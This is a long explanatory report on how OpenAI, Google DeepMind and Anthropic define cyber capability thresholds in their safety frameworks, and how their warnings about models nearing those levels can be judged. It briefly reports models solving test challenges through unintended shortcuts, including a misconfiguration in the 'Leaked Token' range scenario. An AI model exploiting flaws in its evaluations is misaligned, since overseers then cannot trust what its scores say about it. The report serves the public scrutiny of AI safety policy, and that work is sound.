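# How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic warned that coming AI models would reach high cyber capability

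## What the safety frameworks count as a cyber threshold

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build some of the world's most capable AI models. These are large programs, trained on text and code, that answer questions, write software and increasingly operate computers on their own. A model needs largely the same skills to repair software as to break into it. Since 2025, all three companies have publicly warned that their coming models would, or might soon, be good enough at hacking to pose a serious danger.

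These warnings refer to safety frameworks that the companies had already published. The frameworks are policies that name dangerous capability levels and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF) in May 2024.

### Why developers set thresholds in advance

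The idea came partly from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written by one of the people who developed it with METR, gives the idea's first aim as creating "forcing functions". If a company has declared it unsafe to train a model with capability X without protection Y, its staff have a reason to build Y before X arrives, because otherwise they would delay their own product.

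Most developers measure what a model can do, as a compromise between measuring computing power and estimating risk directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three companies belong, compared these options in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The computing power that went into a model is easy to add up, but more of it does not always mean more risk. A direct estimate of risk would be a better guide if anyone could make one reliably.

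A developer may release a model that crosses a threshold if the matching safeguards are ready. Some safeguards limit misuse. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, monitors for attackers, and gives only vetted customers the full abilities. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the safeguards. The frameworks deal only with extreme outcomes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which is well above the harm from ordinary fraud and ransomware.

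### The cyber levels side by side

A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to the people who maintain the software. For example, if an attacker discovers that a router accepts a blank password and the manufacturer doesn't know, that flaw is a zero-day. An exploit is the code or method used to take advantage of a flaw.

The table gives the levels from the first half of 2025, as defined in OpenAI's April revision, version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) from February, and version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) from May.

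| Developer and level | What the model can do | What the developer owes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Safeguards against misuse before outside release; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use; strong security for the weights |
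| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards of a Critical standard |
| Google, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Can "significantly assist with high impact cyber attacks", cutting their overall cost by a factor of ten or more | An approved safety case before general release; weight security at level 2 on a scale from the research institute RAND |
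| Google, Cyber Autonomy Level 1 | Drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks on organisations with "a limited security posture" | The same |
| Anthropic, Cyber Operations | Can "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" | Continued assessment and testing, before or after release; no fixed safeguards |

OpenAI's High level describes a world with many more of the attacks that already happen, because skilled labour no longer limits them, while its Critical level describes attacks with no ready precedent. Most of the duties at High apply at release, but those at Critical apply during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell the model. In April 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out what Critical safeguards would consist of, and it expected to revise the framework before any model reached that level. Read literally, the April 2025 version therefore requires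 OpenAI to stop work on a model if it finds that the model has reached Critical.

OpenAI's description of the High level has also changed slightly. In a post of 10 December 2025, it described the level as the ability to develop working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems, or to "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. The framework refers to automating, which is much more demanding than assisting. But a zero-day exploit against a well-defended system is a harder test than an "operationally relevant" flaw, so a model could plausibly meet one description and not the other.

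Google defines its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Despite the name, Cyber Uplift Level 1 is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. It is based on the money and effort needed to attack well-protected organisations or critical national infrastructure, compared with what an attacker would need using the AI tools of 2024. It requires a safety case, which is a written argument, open to checking, that the risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. Google asked for only modest protection of the weights because it reasoned that cyber defence may improve along with attack. Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) replaced the tenfold figure with uplift sufficient for "additional expected harm at severe scale" and dropped the separate autonomy level.

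Unlike OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic has no firm cyber threshold. Its 2025 policy set firm thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, each tied to a set of safeguards. It put cyber operations on a separate list of abilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards later. Anthropic said it was waiting because defensive uses of the same skills might make a higher standard unnecessary. It committed to little more than consulting experts and considering staged or tiered access. The Frontier Model Forum nonetheless included the Cyber Operations wording in its comparison of members' cyber thresholds, which makes the policy look firmer than it was. A February 2026 rewrite did not add a cyber threshold, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), from July, still lacks one.

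The three companies measure "high cyber capability" differently. OpenAI asks whether a model has removed a bottleneck to attacks, Google originally asked how much cheaper an attack had become, and Anthropic described a worrying ability without fixing the point at which it would act. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that words such as "significantly" leave each company much room for interpretation. The duties are also somewhat flexible. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk does not meaningfully rise. Google's framework also lets it consider what other public models can already do.

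### What the tests can show

Testers use prepared exercises to assess whether a model could cripple a power grid, because developers can't let it attack a real one. Two kinds of exercise matter most for the warnings.

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a security exercise in which the solver must break into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string. In a simple one, the model gets the address of a mock web shop, finds that the search box passes commands straight to the database, and uses this flaw to read the string. A cyber range is an emulated computer network in which testers check whether a model can carry out a multi-step attack. The model might start on a receptionist's computer in an imaginary company and have to find the other machines, steal an administrator's password and copy a file from a locked-down server.

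OpenAI says it tests for the most an attacker could get out of a model. It uses a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds and adds the best available scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools and lets it work through many steps. A model that fails simple exercises even with this help is unlikely to get far against a defended bank, so good scores are necessary to show that a model is dangerous.

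Results from capture-the-flag challenges and cyber ranges are not sufficient evidence of a model's cyber capability, and the Frontier Model Forum lists several reasons. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model is told from the start to find a flag, whereas a real intruder works with much vaguer aims. Solutions to public challenges circulate online, so the answers may have been in a model's training data. Ranges are more realistic, but they may have no defenders, so a clumsy attack that would set off alarms in a real company can succeed. Developers also use different scaffolding, so their scores are hard to compare. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it no longer distinguishes a strong model from a much stronger one.

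Discovering a zero-day in real software is stronger evidence, because the model could not have memorised the answer. Nearly every company in the Forum's comparison treats it as a major marker. But one flaw in one program falls far short of flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems", and the Forum advises companies to decide on the whole body of evidence. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of results would be conclusive.

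A low score is also limited evidence that a model is safe, because users may later find better ways to draw out its ability. OpenAI therefore regards any single round of testing as a lower bound. Given these limits, a developer whose model starts to do well loses its evidence of safety before it has firm evidence of danger. Anthropic expected this situation to last for "a substantial period". Where it had thresholds, its rule was to act as though a model had passed one unless it could show that the model was safely below it. This is a precautionary rating, meaning one given without proof that the model has reached the level. OpenAI's first High rating in cyber, announced in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), was precautionary. OpenAI calls the test score at which it can no longer rule a level out a canary threshold.

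### Four ways of giving warning

Companies have announced the possible crossing of a cyber threshold in four ways. The company's risk of being wrong varies greatly among them, though news coverage tends to treat them alike.

Google's testing routine includes an alert threshold, a test score set below the CCL. When a model reaches that score, it is a warning that the CCL may be reached before the next round of tests. Google then has to assess how close the model is and draw up a response plan. Under the February 2025 text, the plan could range from extra testing, if the model was still far from the CCL, to a hold on release or further development. An alert warns only that the CCL may be reached, so it isn't proved wrong if the next round finds that no model has reached it. Repeated alerts with no crossing would show that Google had set the threshold too low, but it would be worse if a model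 reached the CCL with no earlier alert.

A system card is the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and safety measures. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model of November 2025, OpenAI placed the model below High but wrote that it expected "models to cross the High cybersecurity threshold in the near future". The forecast gives no date and names no model. OpenAI did not promise any action in that sentence, although its framework obliges it to start work on safeguards once a system "appears likely to cross" a threshold. The forecast fails if no model reaches High in the near future, and readers have to decide for themselves how long that is. Given how often OpenAI releases models, a year would be a generous limit.

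In its December 2025 post, OpenAI said it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. This is a statement about the company's own conduct, so a model that came in below High would not contradict it. OpenAI would contradict it by launching a model without running the tests or preparing the safeguards, but outsiders can see only part of that. OpenAI also predicted that models would continue on their current trajectory, but Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) pointed out that the company had not said when the first High model would come or what type it would be.

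In August 2026 OpenAI said publicly that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model that already existed. It had assessed earlier models at High. The statement describes the evidence OpenAI had at the time, so later tests that put Astra below Critical would not make it false. Refuting it would require showing that this evidence was enough to rule out Critical. This makes it the hardest of the four statements to refute, yet it involves the heaviest duties, because Critical is the level that can stop development under OpenAI's framework.

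### Judging a warning

Three questions apply to every case: was the warning right, how early was it, and what did it change?

Whether a warning was right depends on what counts as crossing the threshold. A precautionary rating confirms that the company had good reason to worry, but not that the model can do what the threshold describes. How early a warning was depends on its lead time, the number of days between the public warning and the event it warned of. A warning published on the same day as the model has a lead time of zero. A company can warn far in advance and be almost certain to be right if it is vague about when the event will happen. A warning may have led the company to change its own safeguards or access rules, and software maintainers, governments or customers may have used the notice to prepare.

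These forecasts are harder to judge because the company that made them usually also decides whether they came true. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board of directors can reverse the decision. At Google, an internal governance function decides whether a safety case is adequate. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and inform the board before going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* makes the related criticism that the risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026 "still largely rely on self-reporting".

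Axios recalls that OpenAI warned in June 2025 of coming models with a high bioweapons risk, and in July released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. OpenAI itself assigned the rating that made its forecast appear accurate. A company in that position could be biased in either direction. If it has already issued a warning and built the safeguards, it loses little by declaring the level reached, and it looks prescient. But it has a strong commercial reason to find that the model falls just short if its safeguards aren't ready. Results from outside testers are the natural check, and OpenAI's framework provides for independent evaluation where the company deems that a release warrants it, "when available and feasible".

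## Google's early-warning alert on Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, had reached the alert threshold for the Cyber Uplift Level 1 critical capability level (CCL) but not the CCL itself. Over the next nine months Google tested three stronger models and found that each had also passed the alert threshold without reaching the CCL. Midway through that period, Google rewrote the definition of the CCL, which makes the warning harder to judge.

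### What an alert means

Alert thresholds are meant to cover the time between rounds of testing. Google wrote in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it sets them "significantly below the actual CCLs". If a model scores below the threshold, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next regular round will reach the CCL.

Google needs to set the alert threshold below the CCL by at least the most that capability can grow between two rounds of tests. If a model tests below the threshold, capability will then still be below the CCL at the next round. If a model tests at or above the threshold, the test can't rule out that the next model will reach the CCL.

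This only works if Google can estimate *g* reasonably well. Google assumes that capability grows without large sudden leaps, which it calls approximate continuity. A new training method could cause such a leap, so Google also tests outside the schedule when a model looks far better than the last one. The assurance is also weaker if the tests understate what a model can do, because the model is then closer to the CCL than it appears.

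An alert works much like a car's fuel light. The driver can assume there is enough petrol to reach the next station until the light comes on, and then has to start checking, though the car may still get there comfortably. Likewise, an alert means Google can no longer assume a model will stay below the CCL, but it does not predict that one will cross it by any particular date.

Google's tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any CCL, and its tests of 2.5 Pro found that the model reached none. After the alert, Google could no longer use an earlier model's results to conclude that a later one was unlikely to reach the cyber CCL. When it updated 2.5 Pro on 6 May 2025, it relied on the March version's results for weapons of mass destruction, AI research and deception, because that version had stayed below those alert thresholds. For cyber, it reran some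 of the tests and found that the updated version was also below the CCL.

Google attached a loose time frame to the alert. It wrote that models "may reach the CCL in the foreseeable future", and elsewhere in the card that it was possible that revisions "in the next few months" would produce one that did. It gave no probability. It also left out its regular testing interval and the score that triggers an alert, so readers could not work out a date.

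### The tests behind the alert

Google already had a set of capture-the-flag challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 75 of the 76 easy ones, 10 of the 13 medium ones and 1 of the 13 hard ones. Google used the challenges only to test for Cyber Autonomy Level 1, the separate level for attacks that a model largely carries out by itself. A model that fails them can't automate a whole attack, but it might still save a human attacker a great deal of time on parts that the challenges don't cover. Google therefore needed a broader test for uplift.

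The new test, which Google later called its key-skills benchmark, follows a framework that Rodriguez and colleagues published in 2025. Google used threat intelligence and expert advice to choose a representative set of real attacks, then worked out which skills an attacker needs for them. It settled on four:

- reconnaissance, which means finding and researching information about a target;
- tool development, which means writing software for the attack;
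- tool usage, which means handling both common and specialist security tools;
- operational security, which means staying hidden during and after the attack.

An outside company supplied 50 challenges that match these skills. Google's results cover 48 of them: 8 easy (college student level), 28 medium (graduate student level), and 12 hard (experienced security professional level). Each challenge isolates one bottleneck in an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw.

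Google treats the scores as a proxy for how much cheaper a model would make a serious attack. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) explains how the company estimates costs. Google studied more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, espionage and self-spreading worms. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two experts per case what each phase had cost. It then estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

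These estimates help explain why the benchmark has to cover several skills. If one phase accounts for 60% of an attack's cost and a model makes that phase free, the attack still costs 40% of what it did before. The CCL, as defined in early 2025, required a tenfold saving, so a model would have to help with nearly all the expensive phases to reach it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges, enough to pass the alert threshold. Google judged that the model was still below the CCL because it struggled with most of the hard challenges, which Google described as "representative of real-world scenarios". Google's next main model solved almost all of these challenges.

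### When Google published the warning

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, before it published its warning about the model. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not yet published a model card, in apparent violation of its promises to governments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, for example, Google had committed to disclosing its models' capabilities and being open about its risk assessments. A Google spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a fuller safety report was "forthcoming".

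The card's 9 May edition contains the alert, so Google first published the alert between 15 and 45 days after the release. It probably did so before day 45, because that edition refers to earlier ones and adds separate updates for the 6 May version of the model below the original findings.

The alert still had some use after the delay because it concerned later models, but outsiders got less notice. If Google had finished its cyber tests by 25 March, for instance, software maintainers and governments could have known the result two to six weeks earlier. The spokesperson mentioned internal development and assurance evaluations but not the tests under the safety framework, so the statement does not show whether Google knew of the alert when it released the model.

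In the card, Google promised to test models more often and speed up its work on mitigations. It did not announce a hold on any release, though its framework allowed one.

### Deep Think and the September rewrite

Google published its later results in the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the November report on Gemini 3 Pro and the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). The table compares them with the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

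| Model | Results published | Hard key-skills challenges solved | Other cyber results | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March version | May 2025 | 4 of 12 | 11 of 28 medium challenges | Alert reached, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 6 May version | May 2025 | 4 of 12 | 13 of 28 medium challenges | CCL not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | 4 of 12 | 17 of 28 medium challenges | Alert still met, CCL not reached |
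| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 11 of 12 | 0 of 13 new end-to-end challenges | Alert still met, CCL not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No score given | Stronger than Gemini 3 Pro | Alert still met, CCL not reached |

Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google ran its full set of tests on the model because of "exceptional differences" from 2.5 Pro. Approximate continuity requires this kind of unscheduled check. Deep Think did better than 2.5 Pro on the medium challenges but not on the hard ones. On the older capture-the-flag set, it solved all 13 medium challenges and 3 of the 13 hard ones.

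By then Google had begun to act on its response plan. On 1 August 2025, twelve weeks after the May card, it reported that it had deployed mitigations for Cyber Uplift Level 1 and was still testing more often. It also said it already protected model weights at level 2 on RAND's scale. Google mentioned this when discussing biological and chemical weapons, but its framework set the same level for the cyber CCL. Google had therefore already met one of the duties that would follow if a model reached that CCL.

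On 22 September 2025 Google published version 3.0 of its framework, which replaced the tenfold figure with the "severe scale" wording. Google also changed the baseline for judging a new model from the AI tools of 2024 to no generative AI at all.

One change makes the definition easier to meet, and the other makes it harder. If an attack costs $1 million without AI and $500,000 with the tools of 2024, the old definition required a model to bring the cost down to $50,000. Under the new one, Google counts the whole saving from $1 million, including the part that older tools already provided. But cheaper attacks are no longer enough. Google also has to conclude that they would lead to severe additional harm, which depends on how many attackers would use the model, how often they would succeed and how much damage they would do.

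Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) gave Google's reasons in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. They wrote that the framework should address risks in proportion to their severity, and that Google had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that call for the strictest governance. Google added in its November report that the new method assesses real-world harm more directly than the old one, which mainly assessed capability in isolation.

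This is a reasonable aim, because a model could make an attack ten times cheaper without much effect if few attackers could use it or if those who could already had plenty of money. But the new definition is harder for outsiders to check. Another team could try to estimate a tenfold reduction in cost, whereas Google puts no figure on "severe scale" in the framework.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the harder tests

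Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in November 2025, two of them through unintended shortcuts. Google's experts read the transcripts and counted both, concluding that the shortcuts had made the tasks only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended. Excluding those two would leave 9 of 12, still a large improvement.

The size of the improvement depends on which Gemini 2.5 score is used as the baseline. In November Google reported that "Gemini 2.5 models" had solved 6 of 12 challenges, but its May and August cards had given 4 of 12 for both 2.5 Pro and Deep Think. The 12 challenges came from the same set, so Google had most likely changed how it ran them. In November, a model got between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success. It could also search the web, whereas in May Google had barred internet access in some of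 its other cyber tests. With more attempts or better tools, the same model would solve more challenges. The 6 could also be the best or combined score of several versions, since Google did not attribute it to a single model.

The rise from 6 to 11 is therefore a fairer measure of progress than the rise from 4 to 11. If better testing explains the difference between 4 and 6, the first score understated Gemini 2.5 Pro's capability in May 2025, and Google's safety buffer was smaller than it appeared.

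Google had expected the old challenges to become too easy for its models, and had worked with the same outside company on 13 harder ones. These simulate whole attacks, in which a model might have to scout a network, exploit a flaw to get in, map the machines inside and then exploit a second flaw. The new set covers all seven types of attack in the framework of Rodriguez and colleagues. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of the 13 from start to finish. Google called these results preliminary, but wrote that they "confirm" that the model is below the CCL.

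"Confirm" is too strong. The CCL is about how much a model helps attackers, and most attackers are people who can take over when the model gets stuck. A model that completed four stages of a five-stage attack would score zero on an end-to-end test, yet it could save a skilled intruder weeks of work. Google made a similar point in May, when it declined to use its older capture-the-flag challenges to rule out uplift. The number of stages Gemini 3 Pro completed would be better evidence, but Google published only the end-to-end score of zero.

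Google's security experts reviewed all the results before deciding. Outside evaluators also tested a similar earlier version of the model with their own methods. They found that it beat human baselines for speed on some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates), but did worse on hard tasks than on easy ones. Google's cybersecurity team judged these findings consistent with its own.

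Under the approach described in the November report, if Google can't rule out that a model has reached a CCL, it labels the model that way as a precaution and applies mitigations. Google had at first been unable to rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but concluded after further analysis that it hadn't. Google did not use this label for Gemini 3 Pro's cyber capability, but it kept its cyber mitigations in place as a precaution and judged that they substantially reduced the risk.

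### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the changes of April 2026

Google published much less about the next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. In February 2026 it reported that the model had stronger cyber capabilities than Gemini 3 Pro and had reached the alert threshold, but was still below the CCL. It gave no scores on either set of challenges. Scores on the new set would have been the most informative, since Gemini 3 Pro had already solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the old set. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that Google had run the framework tests but published only a quick summary.

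One of the few details concerns Deep Think, which had become an optional mode of the model. In cyber tests, Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary model once Google accounted for the cost of running it. Even with a large computing budget, it showed no sign of greater capability. This is some reassurance that attackers couldn't get much further by paying for more reasoning, at least with that mode.

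On 17 April 2026 Google revised its rules again in *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1*. The main addition was a set of Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and cover harm that is significant but not severe. For example, the TCL for weapons of mass destruction applies when a model gives attackers with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a significant attack. Google assesses models against TCLs and applies proportionate safeguards. In an update to their post, Flynn and colleagues said the new levels would help Google spot less extreme risks sooner.

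Google has no TCL for cyber, although it wrote that it may add more TCLs in future. A cyber TCL would have suited models like Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google judged to be past the alert but short of severe harm. A TCL would require Google to find the remaining risk acceptable before releasing the model outside the company, in addition to the response plan that follows an alert.

Google also changed its description of alert thresholds from "significantly below" the CCLs in May 2025 to "marginally earlier" in the new glossary. A smaller gap can be just as safe if Google tests more often, because models then have less time to improve between tests. Google did promise more frequent tests after the alert, but it does not give this as a reason for the change. Its list of changes in version 3.1 mentions the glossary but not the alert thresholds.

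Under version 3.1, Google's plan for responding to an alert may include moving the threshold. Google may do this to keep the buffer "appropriate" if it judges that the model is still far from the CCL and that the risk is acceptable. Resetting the threshold could end a standing alert. Version 3.0 already let Google adjust the threshold when models were improving too fast for the buffer, but it suggested extra assessments for a model that set off an alert while still far from the CCL.

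Google also made the rules stricter by raising the recommended protection for the weights of models at the cyber CCL to what it calls Security Level 2+. This level adds defences against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. The defences may include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response.

### Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber and Gemini 4 Argon

In July 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) presented Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialised security model with restricted access. Google's Big Sleep team built a test of whether models could find critical, well-hidden flaws in very complex software such as the Chrome and Safari browsers. Without its safety guardrails, the specialised model did significantly better on this test than the ordinary Gemini 3.5 Flash and the newer 3.6 Flash. It also beat 3.5 Flash at finding flaws in changes to Chrome's code. Nobody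 had publicly disclosed those flaws, so the models could not have learned the answers in training.

These results are closer to real attacks than capture-the-flag scores are, though finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. They also pose a problem for approximate continuity. If Google can make a model much better at security work through specialised development, tests of the general model are weak evidence of what a variant could do a few months later. Google would have to test each specialised model separately.

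Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that would roll out soon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the first users were a select group of trusted cyber defenders in Google's Fairwind Program. Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software that hospitals worldwide use. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the model's safety on 13 October, 13 days after the announcement. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public before publishing the alert.

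From May 2025 to February 2026, each time Google reported whether a model had reached the cyber CCL, it said the model had not. It is uncertain whether any model since then, including Argon, has reached it. Argon's staged release does not settle the question, because Google has applied cyber safeguards to models below the CCL since 2025. Google also does not promise in its framework to announce publicly that a model has reached a CCL. If a model does so and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, Google says only that it aims to share information with the appropriate government authorities.

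### A sound warning, a false alarm or a moved threshold

Google's alert was useful because it came shortly before a large improvement in its models' scores, even though nine months later the company still placed its best model below the CCL. In May 2025 Google had said only that a model might reach the CCL within a few months. About six months after the alert, its models were solving nearly all of the hard challenges, up from half. Responding to the alert required little from Google beyond extra testing and earlier work on safeguards.

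There is more evidence for the suspicion that Google moved the threshold. In May 2025 Google placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below the CCL because it failed most of the hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro passed almost all of them. By then Google had a new definition of the CCL and a harder set of tests, and it relied on the harder tests to place the model below the CCL. A company that wanted to avoid declaring the level reached could have done the same.

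The alert for weapons of mass destruction seems to have ended because Google changed its framework. Deep Think had reached the alert threshold in August 2025. In November, Google found that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached it "under the updated FSF", which Google described as better calibrated to real-world harm. Yet Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and showed no significant change on another.

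In cyber, by contrast, the alert stayed on under the new framework. Google had good reason to add harder tests, since Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11 of the 12 old ones, and it published that score alongside the 0 of 13 on the new tests, which let readers see how far the model had progressed. These facts don't prove that Gemini 3 Pro would have stayed below the old CCL. Google's cyber tests are meant to help estimate how much a model reduces the cost of an attack, so Google could have reported whether Gemini 3 Pro reached the tenfold reduction. Without that result, outsiders can't tell whether the new framework changed Google's conclusion about the model's cyber capability or only how that conclusion was worded.

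The alert seems to have been a sound warning of rising capability, but Google then appears to have changed the standard for judging whether a model had reached the CCL. The alert's lead time can't be measured until Google declares that a model has reached the CCL, which makes it hard to compare with the other companies' warnings. If Google did rate Argon at the CCL, the public had nearly 17 months' notice between the May 2025 card and Argon's announcement, although the CCL would no longer be the level that Google had warned about.

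## OpenAI's warnings of November and December 2025

Between 18 November and 18 December 2025, OpenAI warned three times that its models were nearing the High level of cyber capability. It based the warnings on a steep rise in its own test scores, although an outside company that tested the same model found no improvement. OpenAI also described the High level in two ways during that month, which makes it harder to tell exactly what it was forecasting.

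### Three statements in thirty days

The first warning appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), which covers a model for long programming jobs. OpenAI called the model the most cyber-capable it had deployed, but placed it below the High threshold. It expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue" and models to cross that threshold "in the near future". A day later, OpenAI wrote in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) that it was preparing for models to reach High and had not seen a meaningful increase in large-scale abuse.

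OpenAI gave its second warning on 10 December in a post about cyber defence, *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). It wrote that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach" High. Eight days later it released the card for its next coding model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025). OpenAI again placed the model below High and repeated the November forecast word for word.

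The two cards make a stronger forecast than the post. In the post, OpenAI expected only that models would "continue on this trajectory" and described how it was planning, and a company can plan for an outcome it considers unlikely.

News coverage blurred this difference. Axios, which saw the post before publication, reported that upcoming models were "likely" to pose a high risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reported that some "may reach" High, which is closer to the post's "could". Axios overstated the post, but probably not OpenAI's view, since "likely" fairly summarizes the cards' forecast.

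None of the three statements named a model, date or probability. OpenAI used the same sentence in November and December, so readers couldn't tell whether it thought the threshold had come closer.

### The rise from 27% to 76%

OpenAI gave one piece of evidence for the trend in its December post. GPT-5 had scored 27% on capture-the-flag challenges in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.

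By November OpenAI was reporting results only for the professional-level challenges. It picks these from public competitions, choosing ones that require chaining at least two steps of an attack. The model works on a Linux computer with common hacking tools installed. OpenAI runs each challenge 16 times and reports a measure called pass@12, which counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. An attacker using the model could therefore expect to solve 76% of the challenges with 12 attempts at each, and the success rate on a single attempt would be lower.

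Starting the trend at GPT-5 makes it look steadier than it was. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in August, it found no improvement over earlier models on these challenges. Its o3 model, released in April, had done best on the professional ones. The scores had therefore been roughly flat for four months before they nearly tripled over the next three months. OpenAI thought it knew what had caused the jump, which matters because a single jump is weak evidence about the next model unless its cause will also apply to that model.

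### Compaction

A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Hacking fills this window quickly because an attacker tries many routes, most of which fail, and each command can return pages of output. Once the window is full, an ordinary model loses the record of its earlier work or has to stop.

Compaction is a way around this limit. When the window is nearly full, the model reduces its record of the work to the most important parts and continues in a fresh window. It repeats this until the task is finished. After hours of scanning a network, for example, it might replace thousands of lines of logs with a short note of which machines it found, which password worked and which routes failed.

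GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model that OpenAI trained to work this way. OpenAI had seen it work on a single task for more than 24 hours. In the cyber tests, the company let it use as many as ten context windows.

OpenAI said one of the main reasons for the model's higher cyber scores was its improved ability to handle long tasks. It explained that searching for flaws involves running many commands and trying different tools in "an almost brute-force approach", so a model that can work for longer will find more of them. It did not say how much of the rise came from compaction and how much from better hacking skills.

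This explanation partly supports the forecast, because OpenAI could use compaction in every later model, so the gain was unlikely to disappear. But the ability to work for longer isn't enough to bring a model to High. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios that this ability was the "forcing function" behind the warning, but that defenders would catch such brute-force attacks "pretty easily". One of the two routes to High in OpenAI's framework is to automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model that succeeds by trying everything would struggle against such targets, because each failed attempt gives defenders another chance to notice.

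### Why OpenAI did not rate the model High

OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that the attackers had needed three skills in each case: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and doing so consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It matched these skills to the capture-the-flag challenges, a cyber range and a public benchmark called CVE-Bench. A model had to excel on all three tests to be rated High, but that alone was not enough.

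The cyber range results improved as sharply as the capture-the-flag scores. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 attempts. GPT-5 had passed none of the four older scenarios still in use, GPT-5-Codex had passed two, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. It also passed two of four new scenarios, one of which required it to break into a web application and then move into the system that manages a company's user accounts. It failed the hardest scenario, which required it to reach a machine through an unstable connection and then gain higher privileges there. OpenAI marked the remaining scenario, Leaked Token, as partly solved because the model had used a configuration mistake that the testers had not intended.

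CVE-Bench tests whether models can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. OpenAI ran 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges without describing the flaws to the model or showing it the source code, and measured success on a single attempt. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 80%. OpenAI judged this too inconsistent for High, because even occasional mistakes, if they form a pattern, are "incompatible with the type of scaled cyber operations" that the level describes.

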